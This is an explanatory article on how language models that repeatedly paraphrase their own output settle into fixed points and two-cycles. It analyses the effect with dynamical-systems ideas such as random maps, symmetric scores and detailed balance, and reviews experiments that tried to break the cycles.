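# Successive paraphrasing by language models as a dynamical system with periodic attractors

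## Repeated rewriting as an iterated function

In successive paraphrasing, a large language model rewords a passage, then repeatedly rewords its own output. The wording often starts to repeat almost at once, even though most sentences allow many paraphrases. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to rephrase "We begin with a prologue." while keeping all of its meaning. The model returned "We start with a prologue." It then rephrased that as "We begin with a prologue." and alternated between the two for the rest of the printed example.

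Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size from Meta, paraphrased the same opening sentence differently. Its first paraphrase was "The story commences with a prologue." and its second was "The narrative begins with a prologue." It then alternated between those two and never returned to the original sentence.

The vocabulary for describing such behaviour comes from the theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when the same rule applies over and over. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, write P for the rewriting step, so that P(T) is the model's paraphrase of the text T. A paraphrase chain starts from a text T(0) and continues by the rule

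T(n+1) = P(T(n)).

P stands for the combination of the model, the wording of the instruction and the settings for generating text, and changing any of these gives a different map. Each call to the model contains only the instruction and the latest text, so when Qwen returned to "We begin with a prologue." it had no record of the earlier round to copy from.

A fixed point is a text that P returns unchanged, so P(T) = T. A two-cycle is a pair of different texts A and B with P(A) = B and P(B) = A, and longer cycles contain more texts. An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a small set of texts that chains starting nearby enter and then stay in. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting texts whose chains end there. The endpoint of a chain is the text, or small set of texts, the chain has settled on when observation stops.

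In the Llama example, the opening sentence is in the basin of a two-cycle but is not part of the cycle. The Qwen chain began on its cycle, so it does not show by itself that any other text leads there. The same sentence, "We begin with a prologue.", can also behave as a fixed point. When Geng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translate it into French and back, it returned word for word in all four rounds they print. Whether a chain stays at a sentence therefore depends on the map as well as the sentence.

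### Greedy decoding and sampling

P is a function in the mathematical sense only if each input has exactly one output, and that depends on how the software turns the model's predictions into text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. With z(w) for the score of token w and θ for a setting known as the temperature, the probability of w is

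p(w) = exp(z(w)/θ) / Σ exp(z(v)/θ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose that after "We" only "begin" and "start" are serious candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 "begin" has a probability of 73%. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so a higher temperature gives the less likely tokens more of a chance. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what sampling approaches as the temperature goes to zero.

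Greedy decoding makes P a function. Each text has exactly one successor, so a chain that returns to an earlier text must repeat the path it took from there. Under sampling, each text instead has a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance that one rewriting step produces any particular text. That chance is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8 at each of ten positions, the paraphrase made of those tokens appears about 11% of the time, and over a hundred such positions it practically never appears. The chain is therefore random, and it can take a different path after returning to an earlier text. Its closest equivalent to a cycle is a recurrent class, a set of texts that the chain never leaves once inside and in which every text can be reached from every other.

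Sampling produces new wording only where the model gives substantial probability to more than one option. Geng and colleagues also ran the prologue example with sampling at temperature 0.7. Llama's sentence kept growing, and by round 50 it described a prologue that "sets the stage by offering essential background information," among other things. In every round they print, Qwen's output was still one of the same two sentences.

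Even greedy decoding is only nearly a function on ordinary servers. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a token's score, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. If two tokens are almost tied, this change can swap their ranking. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 answers matched. A one-sentence paraphrase has few places where such a swap could happen, but a single swap could in principle move a chain into a different basin.

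### Why a greedy chain must repeat, and how soon

Suppose P is a function and there are N possible texts. The list T(0), T(1), ..., T(N) has N+1 entries, so at least two are the same text. Let T(j) be the first entry that matches an earlier one, T(i). Because P always gives the same output for the same text, T(j+1) equals T(i+1), T(j+2) equals T(i+2), and so on. The chain has entered a cycle of length j − i after a "tail" of i steps. *Mapping the Discrete Logarithm* (Cloutier and Holden, 2006) uses the same argument for maps that matter in cryptography. In the Llama example, the tail is one step long and the cycle has length two.

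It is safe to assume finitely many texts, since a model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on length. Wang and colleagues make this assumption for the valid paraphrases of a given text. But the resulting guarantee, that a chain eventually repeats, is very weak. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 strings of ten tokens, so a chain that visited a new one every second could run for the age of the universe without repeating, and this would not contradict the theorem. The theorem therefore cannot explain why Qwen returned to its starting point after two steps.

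A more useful comparison is a random map, which assigns each of the N texts a successor chosen at random. Cloutier and Holden, summarising earlier work by Philippe Flajolet and Andrew Odlyzko, give an average tail of √(πN/8) steps for such a map and an average cycle of the same length, so the first repeat comes after about √(πN/2) steps. The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. After k steps the chain has visited about k texts, so the next step lands on one of them with a probability of about k/N. These probabilities add up to roughly k²/2N, which becomes appreciable once k is around √N.

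For example, a sentence with ten places where the wording could vary and four options at each has 4^10 paraphrases, a little over a million. A random map on a million texts first repeats a text after about 1,250 steps on average. The chance that it repeats within two steps, as Qwen did, is about three in a million.

Chains of rewrites often start repeating quickly. Geng and colleagues started chains from the first sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and with greedy decoding the chains typically reached a fixed point or short cycle after a few steps. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports a similar result for self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own draft. At temperature 0, every abstract in the experiment reached an exact fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. A random map would repeat that fast only on a set of about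 half a dozen texts, and an abstract has vastly more possible versions.

An early repeat is therefore evidence that P does not behave like a random map. P may send many different wordings to the same few texts, or it may tend to undo its last change, and either would make repeats happen much sooner. The length of the cycle is separate evidence. When a random map first repeats on its k-th step, it is equally likely to return to any of the k texts before it, so a cycle of length two is no more likely than any other length up to k. If most cycles had length two, that would need explaining in addition to the early repeats.

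### Settling, and settling on the same text

Chains can settle from every starting text without all settling on the same text. If a model copies its input, its chains settle at once, and there are as many endpoints as there are texts. Chains from a model that answered every request with "We begin with a prologue." would also settle at once, but they would all share a single endpoint. An experimenter who recorded only whether and how fast the chains stopped changing could hardly tell these two models apart.

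Even the random map has several cycles, and every chain settles into one of them, determined by its starting text. The texts that lead to the same cycle form a basin. Cloutier and Holden give the average number of basins as (ln(2N) + γ)/2, where N is the number of texts and γ is about 0.577. For a million texts, this is seven or eight.

Paraphrasing should also produce many endpoints because a paraphrase should keep the meaning of its source. If the model preserves meaning, a sentence about a prologue and a sentence about the United States Senate will end in different places, even if the model strongly favours certain turns of phrase. Geng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report that chains settle from many different starts, but neither group shows chains from different starts reaching the same text. A narrower question is whether several wordings of the same content share an endpoint.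 Answering it requires running a chain from each wording and comparing the endpoints, which is more work than following one chain per sentence.

### Measuring near-repeats

Exact repetition is a strict test for texts longer than a sentence, because changing a single comma produces a new text. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* therefore separates exact fixed points from approximate ones, where consecutive versions have a stable length and differ by only a small edit distance. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text, a common normalisation, gives a value between 0 and 1. Changing "We begin with a prologue." to "We start with a prologue." takes five substitutions in 25 characters, a normalised distance of 0.2. Wang and colleagues base their two-step similarity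 score (τ) on this measure, comparing each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier.

Edit distance does not measure meaning. "The trial was successful" and "The trial was unsuccessful" differ by only two characters. To compare meaning, researchers use a separate model that assigns each sentence an embedding, a long list of numbers treated as a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. A good embedding model should place "The doctor was late" close to "The physician did not arrive on time", though they share few words. The accuracy of this measure depends on the quality of the embedding model.

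Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives every token in the text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4; if it gives every token a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. "The cat sat on the mat" will normally have a lower perplexity than "The cat sat on the theorem". When perplexity falls along a chain, the wording is becoming more predictable to the model. This often happens as a chain settles, but a chain could also move among many different predictable sentences for a long time, so low perplexity alone does not show that it has settled.

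### The difference from training on model output

Repeated paraphrasing is easy to confuse with model collapse, which also involves feeding a model's output back in. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied training each new model on text generated by the previous one. In their main language experiment, they further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. The models first lost information about rare events, and later generations also produced text that the original model would never have produced.

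In that process, the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) change with every generation, whereas a paraphrase chain changes only the text. Geng and colleagues make the same distinction, and add that a fixed rewriting step can increase the diversity of sentences as well as reduce it.

Randomness also has a different effect in each process. In the simplest case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, every new model fits its training data perfectly, and random sampling is the only cause of collapse. A rare event missing from one generation's finite sample has a probability of zero in the next generation and cannot come back. In a paraphrase chain, sampling generally delays repetition, and a wording that does not appear in one round can still appear later because the transition probabilities have not changed.

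The term "fixed point" means something different for paraphrase chains than for models repeatedly fitted to generated text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses a loop of fitting a model to text, generating new text with the model and fitting again. A fixed point of that loop is a probability distribution that reproduces itself after one round, whereas a fixed point of a paraphrase chain is a single text.

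## Why the cycles have length two

When Wang and colleagues followed paraphrase chains for 15 rounds, each text came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. The finite number of texts explains why a chain must repeat, but not why the period is two. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the period, one about the model and one about the task.

### Self-reinforcement and reversibility

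The model-based explanation is that the model reinforces forms it already tends to produce. A human-written sentence may contain wording that the model would rarely produce. The first paraphrase replaces some of it with more typical wording, the second starts from that text, and after a few rounds the chain reaches a small set of phrasings to which the model gives high probability. Wang and colleagues found that perplexity fell along the chains, which is consistent with this explanation. The model itself does not change, so "reinforcement" here means only that each step leaves the next with fewer likely continuations.

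Movement towards the model's most probable wording explains why a chain narrows, but not how many texts it ends up repeating. The chain could just as well stop at one text or cycle among three.

The task-based explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B, so the text from two rounds ago is always a correct answer to the current request. But it is only one of many correct answers. Longer cycles would also follow the instructions. If B paraphrases A and C paraphrases B, then A is normally an acceptable paraphrase of C, so the chain could run A, B, C, A.

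Wang and colleagues call this property invertibility. The term is stricter in mathematics, where an invertible map never sends two different texts to the same text. On a finite set of texts, such a map puts every text on a cycle, and the cycles can have any length. Llama's rewriting step was not invertible in this sense, because both "We begin with a prologue." and "The narrative begins with a prologue." led to "The story commences with a prologue."

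The researchers' main evidence for reversibility is reverse perplexity, which measures how unexpected the earlier text would be as a paraphrase of the later one. It started high and fell until it met the ordinary, forward perplexity. In their limitations section, they write that the reasons for this fall still need investigation.

The idea of self-reinforcement comes from earlier research on repetition within a single output, where older models often repeated the same sentence under greedy decoding. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, placed up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and measured how likely the model was to write it again. After a single copy, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens became more probable. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off, and the rise was faster for sentences that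 were probable to begin with.

This mechanism requires the copies to be in the model's context, but a paraphrase chain keeps nothing from earlier rounds. Within one round, a tendency to copy would favour returning the input unchanged, which gives a fixed point rather than an alternation. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually loop within one output, but it does not determine the loop's length.

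### A toy rule that always ends in a pair

A toy rule, invented here for illustration, shows how reversibility could produce a period of exactly two. It is not a result about any real model.

Suppose a finite set of texts are all paraphrases of each other, and every pair of different texts x and y has a score s(x,y). The score is symmetric, so s(x,y) = s(y,x), and no two pairs have the same score. The rewriting step P(x) returns the text y ≠ x with the highest score s(x,y).

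Suppose the chain has just gone from x to y. Returning to x would score the same as the step just taken, so the next step scores at least as high. If some other text z has a higher score with y, the chain goes to z. Otherwise it returns to x, and from there it must go to y again. A finite set of texts has only finitely many pairs, so the score cannot keep rising. Eventually the chain turns back, and from then on it alternates between two texts.

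For example, take four texts with s(A,B) = 0.6, s(B,C) = 0.7 and s(C,D) = 0.8, and let all other pairs score 0.2. (The ties at 0.2 do no harm, because the chain never has to choose between them.) From A, the best option is B. From B, going on to C scores 0.7 and going back to A only 0.6. From C, going on to D scores 0.8 and going back to B 0.7. From D, nothing beats going back to C, so the chain is

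A, B, C, D, C, D, ...

The chain moves from A to B because B is the best option from A. It never returns to A, even though the scores are symmetric, because B has a better option than A. The same could be true of the opening sentence of the Llama chain.

The same holds in geometry. If each point in a set has an arrow to its nearest neighbour, and no two distances are equal, the only cycles are pairs of points that are each other's nearest neighbours. Each connected group of points contains exactly one such pair, and there can be many groups. Likewise, every chain settles on a pair under the toy rule, but chains from different starts can settle on different pairs.

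The rule can also make repeats come early. Suppose the scores are independent random numbers on a very large set of texts. From A, the chain always reaches one new text, B. It reaches a second only if the best of B's other scores is higher than the best of A's scores, which happens with probability 1/2. It reaches a third only if three such maxima are in rising order, which happens with probability 1/6, and it reaches a k-th with probability 1/k!. The first repeat therefore comes after e steps on average, or about 2.7, however many texts there are, whereas the random map takes longer the more texts there are. The chance of a repeat within two steps, as in the Qwen chain, is 1/2.

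The calculation shows that symmetry alone can account for both the early repeats and the period of two. The figure of 2.7 is not a prediction, because real scores would not be independent: similar sentences should have similar scores.

Symmetry also forces short cycles in some networks of units that are either on or off. All units update at once, and each turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. If the weight from unit i to unit j always equals the weight from j to i, the network ends in a fixed point or a two-cycle. In the simplest case, two units each copy the other, so if one starts on and the other off, they swap states at every update. *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (2011) includes an English version of the general proof, which Goles and Olivos published in 1981.

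### What happens without each assumption

The condition y ≠ x represents the instruction to reword. If the rule may also return its input, each text needs a score with itself, and a text becomes a fixed point when this score is higher than its score with any other text. With s(D,D) = 0.9, the example chain becomes A, B, C, D, D, D. Translation into French and back does not include an instruction to change the wording, and it returned "We begin with a prologue." word for word.

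Without symmetry, going back may score lower than the step just taken, and the proof fails. Suppose the steps from A to B, B to C and C to A each score 0.9, while the reverse steps score 0.1. The chain then repeats A, B, C indefinitely. Such one-way preferences seem more likely when the task has a direction, such as making a text better. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), models repeatedly looked for bugs in programs and fixed them. Some chains stopped at fixed points because the model reported no bugs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could fix only one bug per round, its chains entered more cycles, and much longer ones, than when it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a single fix can require a compensating fix later.

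Ties can also produce longer cycles. If every pair among A, B and C has the same score, a tie-breaking rule could send A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Showing the model its previous paraphrase

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model the two most recent paraphrases and required the new text to differ from both. The period rose from two rounds to three. Self-reinforcement alone does not predict this increase, because the new requirement changed which texts the model had to avoid but should have left the phrasings it favours much the same.

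The toy rule behaves similarly if it may return neither the current text nor the previous one. A two-cycle is then impossible. In the four-text example, raise s(B,D) slightly to 0.25 so that there is no tie at D. From D, the chain can no longer go back to C, so it takes B. From B it cannot go back to D, so it takes C, and the whole chain is

A, B, C, D, B, C, D, ...

However, symmetric scores between pairs do not guarantee a period of three. Four texts in a ring, with high scores between neighbours and low scores across the ring, give a cycle of four.

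To guarantee a cycle of three texts, the score has to cover three texts at once. Suppose the model is given x and y and picks the text z with the highest score s(x,y,z), where the order of the three does not matter and no two triples have the same score. In the next round the model is given y and z, and it can pick x again with the same score. The earlier proof then works with triples in place of pairs, and the chain ends by repeating three texts in turn. Wang and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, saying that the text that has just dropped out of the input is a strong candidate because the model has already assigned it high probability and it differs from both texts in the input.

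By the same argument, a model that sees its last three texts and must avoid all of them should show a period of four. This would be easy to test, and the test would be useful because the evidence for the period of three is weak. Wang and colleagues show the pattern in a matrix of differences between rounds but give no score for it. Their appendix lists the prompts for several other experiments but not for this one, so it is unclear how firmly the prompt required a text different from both previous texts.

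### Whether real transition probabilities are symmetric

A natural score for rewriting x as y is the probability p(x→y) that the language model does so. This score is probably not symmetric. For example, a model may be very likely to turn an awkward human sentence into a smooth one, but almost never do the reverse.

The proof can work with a weaker condition. Suppose each text x has a positive weight q(x) such that, for every pair,

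q(x) p(x→y) = q(y) p(y→x).

Then q(x) p(x→y) is a symmetric score. For a given x, q(x) does not depend on y, so the text y with the highest score is also the most probable paraphrase of x. If the equation holds and there are no ties, a chain that always continues with the most probable text other than its input must end in a two-cycle.

Greedy decoding only approximates this choice, because taking the most probable token at each position does not always produce the most probable text. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues instead approximated the choice by generating ten candidates in each round and continuing with the most probable one.

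Physicists call the equation detailed balance. It means that once a random chain has reached its long-run distribution, the chain steps from x to y as often as from y to x, so there is no net circulation around any loop of texts.

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the equation on tasks other than paraphrasing. In one, the model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce a different word with the same sum. If the model moves between two words in both directions, that pair alone cannot test the equation, because some choice of weights always balances it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded attempts, and from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in only 31 of 3,542. Giving ATTITUDE about 114 times the weight of PERSONAL balances the two directions.

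Loops of three words do provide a test, because the weights cancel out and leave

p(A→B) p(B→C) p(C→A) = p(A→C) p(C→B) p(B→A).

GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words, enough to check 140 such loops, and the two products were roughly equal within the measurement error.

Song and colleagues also fitted weights to the data and compared the ratios these imply with the measured ones. On five tasks the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. The lowest value came from a task with five-letter words beginning with S, where simulated data that satisfied the equation exactly gave 0.88. In two controls, where the model's answer served only as the seed for a random string of numbers, the correlation was 0.37 and 0.43. Detailed balance therefore seems to hold approximately, and more closely on some tasks than on others.

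The correlations also leave out the pairs where asymmetry could be strongest. For GPT-5 Nano, they cover 329 word pairs that the model connected in both directions, but not the 8,805 pairs it connected in only one. Song and colleagues sampled these one-way pairs and found that most of the sample satisfied a weaker inequality, but many one-way pairs were observed only once.

In the same word task, Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like the toy rule. Of 100 chains from different starting words, 99 reached ATTITUDE, typically on the first step, and the model then alternated between ATTITUDE and DISCIPLINE. These words are not paraphrases of each other, so a model can alternate between two texts with different meanings. The shared endpoint does not carry over to paraphrasing, because this task required the model to keep only the starting word's letter sum.

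### Comparison with the perplexity data

If p(x→y) were symmetric, forward and reverse perplexity would be about equal from the first round, apart from differences in text length. The reverse value started much higher, so this simplest version of the toy rule is wrong. The version with weights can account for the difference because, under detailed balance, the reverse probability divided by the forward probability equals q(x)/q(y), where x is the earlier text. A high reverse perplexity at the start then means that the human-written text has a much smaller weight than its paraphrase. The gap closes once successive texts have similar weights. On this reading, self-reinforcement explains the move towards texts with larger weights, and reversibility explains why the chain turns back when it can no longer reach a text with a larger weight.

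The convergence of forward and reverse perplexity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it would happen in any exact two-cycle, whatever the cause. When a chain alternates between A and B, the step back from B to A is also the next step forward, so the reverse perplexity of one step is the forward perplexity of the next. The rounds before a chain starts to alternate are more informative, because the two values can differ there.

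In the sampled Llama chain from Geng and colleagues, the sentence about the prologue grew from 5 words to 36. This growth is hard to reconcile with the symmetric account if probabilities are equal in both directions. Detailed balance allows it if longer versions have larger weights, but then the growth should level off, with shortening steps becoming as common as lengthening ones.

Exact cycles of three or more texts would be evidence against the toy rule if decoding was deterministic and the model saw only the latest text. A few such cycles might come from near-ties or from the gap between greedy decoding and the most probable text, but if they were common, symmetry could not be the explanation. Geng and colleagues print two greedy examples, both two-cycles, but do not count their cycles by length.

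The loop test would be more direct. With an open model, a researcher can compute the probability of any paraphrase without sampling. Three paraphrases of one sentence give six probabilities, enough to compare the two products for one loop. If the two products differed widely for many sentences, no choice of weights could make the scores symmetric, and the period of two would need another explanation.

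## Attempts to break the cycle

If a two-cycle is an attractor, a chain of paraphrases should return to it after being disturbed. Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt the cycles by varying the instruction, editing the text between rounds, raising the temperature and changing how they picked the next paraphrase. They ran these tests on 300 paragraphs from ten sources, including news articles, Yelp reviews and Reddit debates.

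When studies of these attempts report a score, it is usually the two-step similarity score τ, which is one minus the average normalised edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. A score of 1 means that the two are always identical. For comparison, when Wang and colleagues ran chains without any disturbance, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on single English sentences and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. Because τ is an average over the whole chain, a chain that only ever repeats approximately can have the same τ as one that starts repeating exactly partway through. For example, τ is 0.70 for a 15-round chain in which every paraphrase differs from the one two rounds earlier by 0.30. It is also 0.70 if the first six comparisons give a distance of 0.65 and the other seven are exact repeats.

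A chain has left its basin only if it ends up somewhere else after the disturbance stops, and a lower τ does not show this either. Kaplanski (2026) drew this distinction in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, for loops in which GPT-4o-mini worked on its own output for 30 steps. Kaplanski inserted text into loops that kept a running transcript, then checked which cluster of similar outputs each loop ended in. With 400 tokens of inserted text, about 67% of the loops ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. But about 35% of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters, because of random sampling alone. Only about 16% of the disturbed loops moved to a new cluster and were still in it at the end.

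Wang and colleagues applied their disturbances throughout the chain, so their scores show how closely a chain repeats while it is being disturbed. The scores don't show whether the chain would have returned to the same pair of texts once the disturbances stopped.

### Changing the instruction

In one test, Wang and colleagues randomly picked one of four prompts in each round, asking the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text. The two-cycle persisted, as it did when they alternated between four models, but they show this only in a matrix of differences between rounds and give no score.

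Choosing at random among the four prompts is a mild disturbance, because the first three mean nearly the same thing. Two texts A and B remain a two-cycle under random prompts as long as all four prompts turn A into B and B into A, even if the prompts have quite different effects on other texts.

Geng and colleagues also compared a detailed prompt about preserving all of the meaning with a bare "Rephrase the following text". With GPT-4o-mini, the choice of prompt affected the number of distinct sentences much less than the choice between greedy decoding and sampling. Alternating between prompts while sampling produced more distinct sentences than using a single prompt, but some sentences still recurred word for word. Swapping similar prompts adds some variation, but neither experiment gives evidence that it moves chains out of their basins.

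Wang and colleagues also used a longer prompt to tell GPT-4o-mini to vary its vocabulary, sentence structures and conjunctions and to avoid repetitive sentence patterns. With this prompt, τ fell from 0.80 to 0.67. The wording was still very predictable, although perplexity rose from 1.19 to 1.33, which means that the typical probability of a token fell from about 84% to 75%.

A τ of 0.67 means that texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average. Wang and colleagues compare this with a distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. If each round's changes were independent of the previous round's, two rounds should usually move a text at least as far as one. They moved it only about half as far, so the second rewrite must have undone much of the first. Wang and colleagues do not say which rounds the 0.68 covers. If it covers only the first paraphrase of each human-written text, which tends to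 change the text more than later ones do, the comparison is weaker.

The long prompt also changes the task by defining a new rewriting step with its own attractors, so the lower τ does not mean that chains escaped the old ones. A step that rewrites more heavily gives a lower τ even if it undoes the same share of the previous step's changes.

The instruction to avoid repetitive patterns did not rule out a two-cycle, because the model had no access to earlier rounds and could avoid repetition only within the current paragraph. The period rose to three only when Wang and colleagues showed the model its previous paraphrase and ruled that out too.

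### Editing the text between rounds

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text at the end of each round. Without edits, τ was 0.77. It fell to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they made random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words.

Synonym replacement lowered the score by 0.04 from the unedited 0.77, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because the unedited score was already 0.03 below the baseline in the long-prompt test. A small effect makes sense. Wang and colleagues observe that after the first paraphrase the models mostly replace words with synonyms anyway, so a synonym edit resembles the changes the model already makes and reverses in every cycle.

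Word swaps had the largest effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that only large structural changes can move a chain out of a stable cycle. However, some of the drop in τ may come directly from the edits. Even if the model repaired every edit and always returned to the same two texts, edited texts from two rounds apart would differ wherever either had a fresh edit. These differences could cover up to 10% of the text, or more for swaps if each one displaces two words. τ could therefore fall by 0.10 or more without the chain leaving its original cycle. The actual drops were 0.11 for insertions and deletions and 0.15 for swaps. This explanation fails if the researchers compared the model's outputs before editing them, but they do not say whether they did.

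Insertions and deletions can also change the meaning. If an edit removes "not" from a sentence, later paraphrases should preserve the new meaning, and the chain will settle on a text that contradicts the original. The chain has then left its basin of attraction, but only because the edit changed the content being paraphrased.

Kaplanski found a related effect in loops that replace the whole text at each step, as paraphrase chains do. Nearly all of these loops ended in a different cluster when the inserted text became the next state, but only 12% to 32% did when the model saw the text for one step and the loop did not store it. A better test of a paraphrase cycle would be to make one small edit to a settled chain, preserving its meaning, and let it run without further edits. Its endpoint could then be compared with those of several unedited copies, to account for differences caused by sampling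 alone.

### Temperature and the choice among candidates

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The paraphrases differed more from one another as the temperature rose, but the alternating pattern was visible at all four settings. At still higher temperatures, the model produced nonsense.

The default top-p setting used in the experiment may have limited the effect of temperature. Top-p sampling restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability, here 0.9. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at some position and that their scores differ by 3. The better token then has a probability of 99% at temperature 0.6, 92% at 1.2 and 88% at 1.5. The other token cannot appear until the temperature reaches about 1.4, so only the highest of the experiment's four temperatures would allow it.

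The rule for choosing the next paraphrase may matter more. By default, Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates, which removes much of the randomness that sampling adds. For a ten-token paraphrase in which each token has probability 0.8, a single draw has about an 11% chance of producing it. If it is the most probable paraphrase, ten independent draws will include it, and it will therefore be kept, 68% of the time. If the step back to the previous text is equally likely, the chance of reaching this paraphrase and returning in two rounds rises from about 1% with single draws to 46%.

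The wording of a whole paragraph can vary at too many positions for ten samples to include the most probable version. The rule still favours more predictable candidates, so it should make successive paragraphs more similar in wording without making them repeat exactly.

Wang and colleagues tried selecting the candidate paraphrase with the lowest perplexity, the one with the highest, or one at random. Choosing the lowest is nearly the same as the default. Choosing the highest weakened the cycle but moved the paraphrases' embeddings further from those of the original texts.

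The highest-perplexity rule can favor paraphrases that change the meaning. A paraphrase may be improbable because its wording is new or because it adds or omits a claim, and perplexity does not distinguish these cases. The model also never sees the original after the first round, so it cannot correct earlier mistakes. Random choice weakened the cycle with much less loss of meaning than the highest-perplexity rule, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for that reason.

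Picking one of ten independent samples at random is the same as drawing a single sample, so the recommended method is ordinary sampling. Its cycle is weaker, which means that the selection rule produced part of the effect in the main experiment.

Geng and colleagues provide an independent check because they drew only one paraphrase per round, with a similar temperature of 0.7 and the same top-p setting. GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the text, and far fewer with greedy decoding. Exact repetition in this model clearly depends heavily on the decoding rule. Qwen, however, kept alternating between its two sentences about the prologue even with sampling.

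The looser alternation could persist without the selection rule. A chain can produce a new string in every round and still alternate between two groups of similar texts, which a count of distinct sentences would not detect. When Geng and colleagues sampled chains of paragraphs, whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word within 50 rounds, but single sentences often did. The sentence "Suddenly, the ghost appears." turned up 41 times.

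A researcher could measure how much of the cycle comes from the selection rule by running the same texts with and without it and comparing τ. They would also need to measure the distance between neighbouring rounds, because a chain that hardly changes also has a high τ. Without this comparison, the temperature experiment mainly shows that the cycle is still detectable despite the noise around it if the experimenter keeps choosing the most probable candidate. Choosing candidates at random is a stronger intervention because it replaces a nearly deterministic map with a random one.

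### A test on news classification

Wang and colleagues also tested whether weaker cycles have a practical benefit. They used five-round paraphrase chains to create extra training examples for classifiers that sorted articles from the AG News dataset by topic. The classifiers were based on BERT, an older language model from Google. Their accuracy was 83.10% without extra examples, 83.80% with chains that kept the lowest-perplexity candidate, and 84.41% with chains that kept the highest.

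These gains are small. If the researchers used the standard test set of 7,600 articles, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. They report no repeated training runs, and they give no results for random choice, which they recommend, or for several separate paraphrases of each original article. Even if the gains are real, they may come from more varied examples, which would not require a chain of paraphrases.

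The results table also gives a "2-periodicity" value for each strategy, with 3.38 for the lowest-perplexity rule and 4.15 for the highest. Their meaning is unclear, but they cannot be τ, which never exceeds 1. The table marks lower values as better, but that would make the highest-perplexity rule the more periodic one, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' description of it. The values may be Vendi scores, although the paper does not confirm this. Wang and colleagues use that score elsewhere in the paper to estimate the effective number of different items in a set. For five paraphrases, it would lie between 1 and 5, and a higher value would mean more variety.

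### Models in conversation

Attempts to restore variety have also had little success in conversations between models. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to each other with no topic or task. In the longest runs, of 1,000 rounds, the vocabulary kept growing but the content stayed fairly close to where it began. The researchers then tried thirteen interventions, most of them for 200 rounds, but none reliably restored a wider range of meaning. The interventions included different temperatures, prompts that forbade repetition, groups of different models and training that rewarded diversity.

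Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36-fold. Yet the average distance between the embeddings of later rounds and those of the first ten fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and much of the text was incoherent. Moderate temperatures generally produced the most movement in meaning. Inserting unrelated passages every 30 rounds shifted the conversations only temporarily. Training that rewarded diversity made separate runs differ more from each other, but mainly because each run repeated its own kind of nonsense. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could have missed modest improvements.

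These results do not apply directly to paraphrasing, which is supposed to preserve meaning. By Kong and colleagues' measures, a perfect paraphrase chain would count as collapsed, however varied its wording. In the conversations, new words also kept appearing while the range of meaning stayed narrow, which is nearly the opposite of the pattern in a paraphrase cycle.

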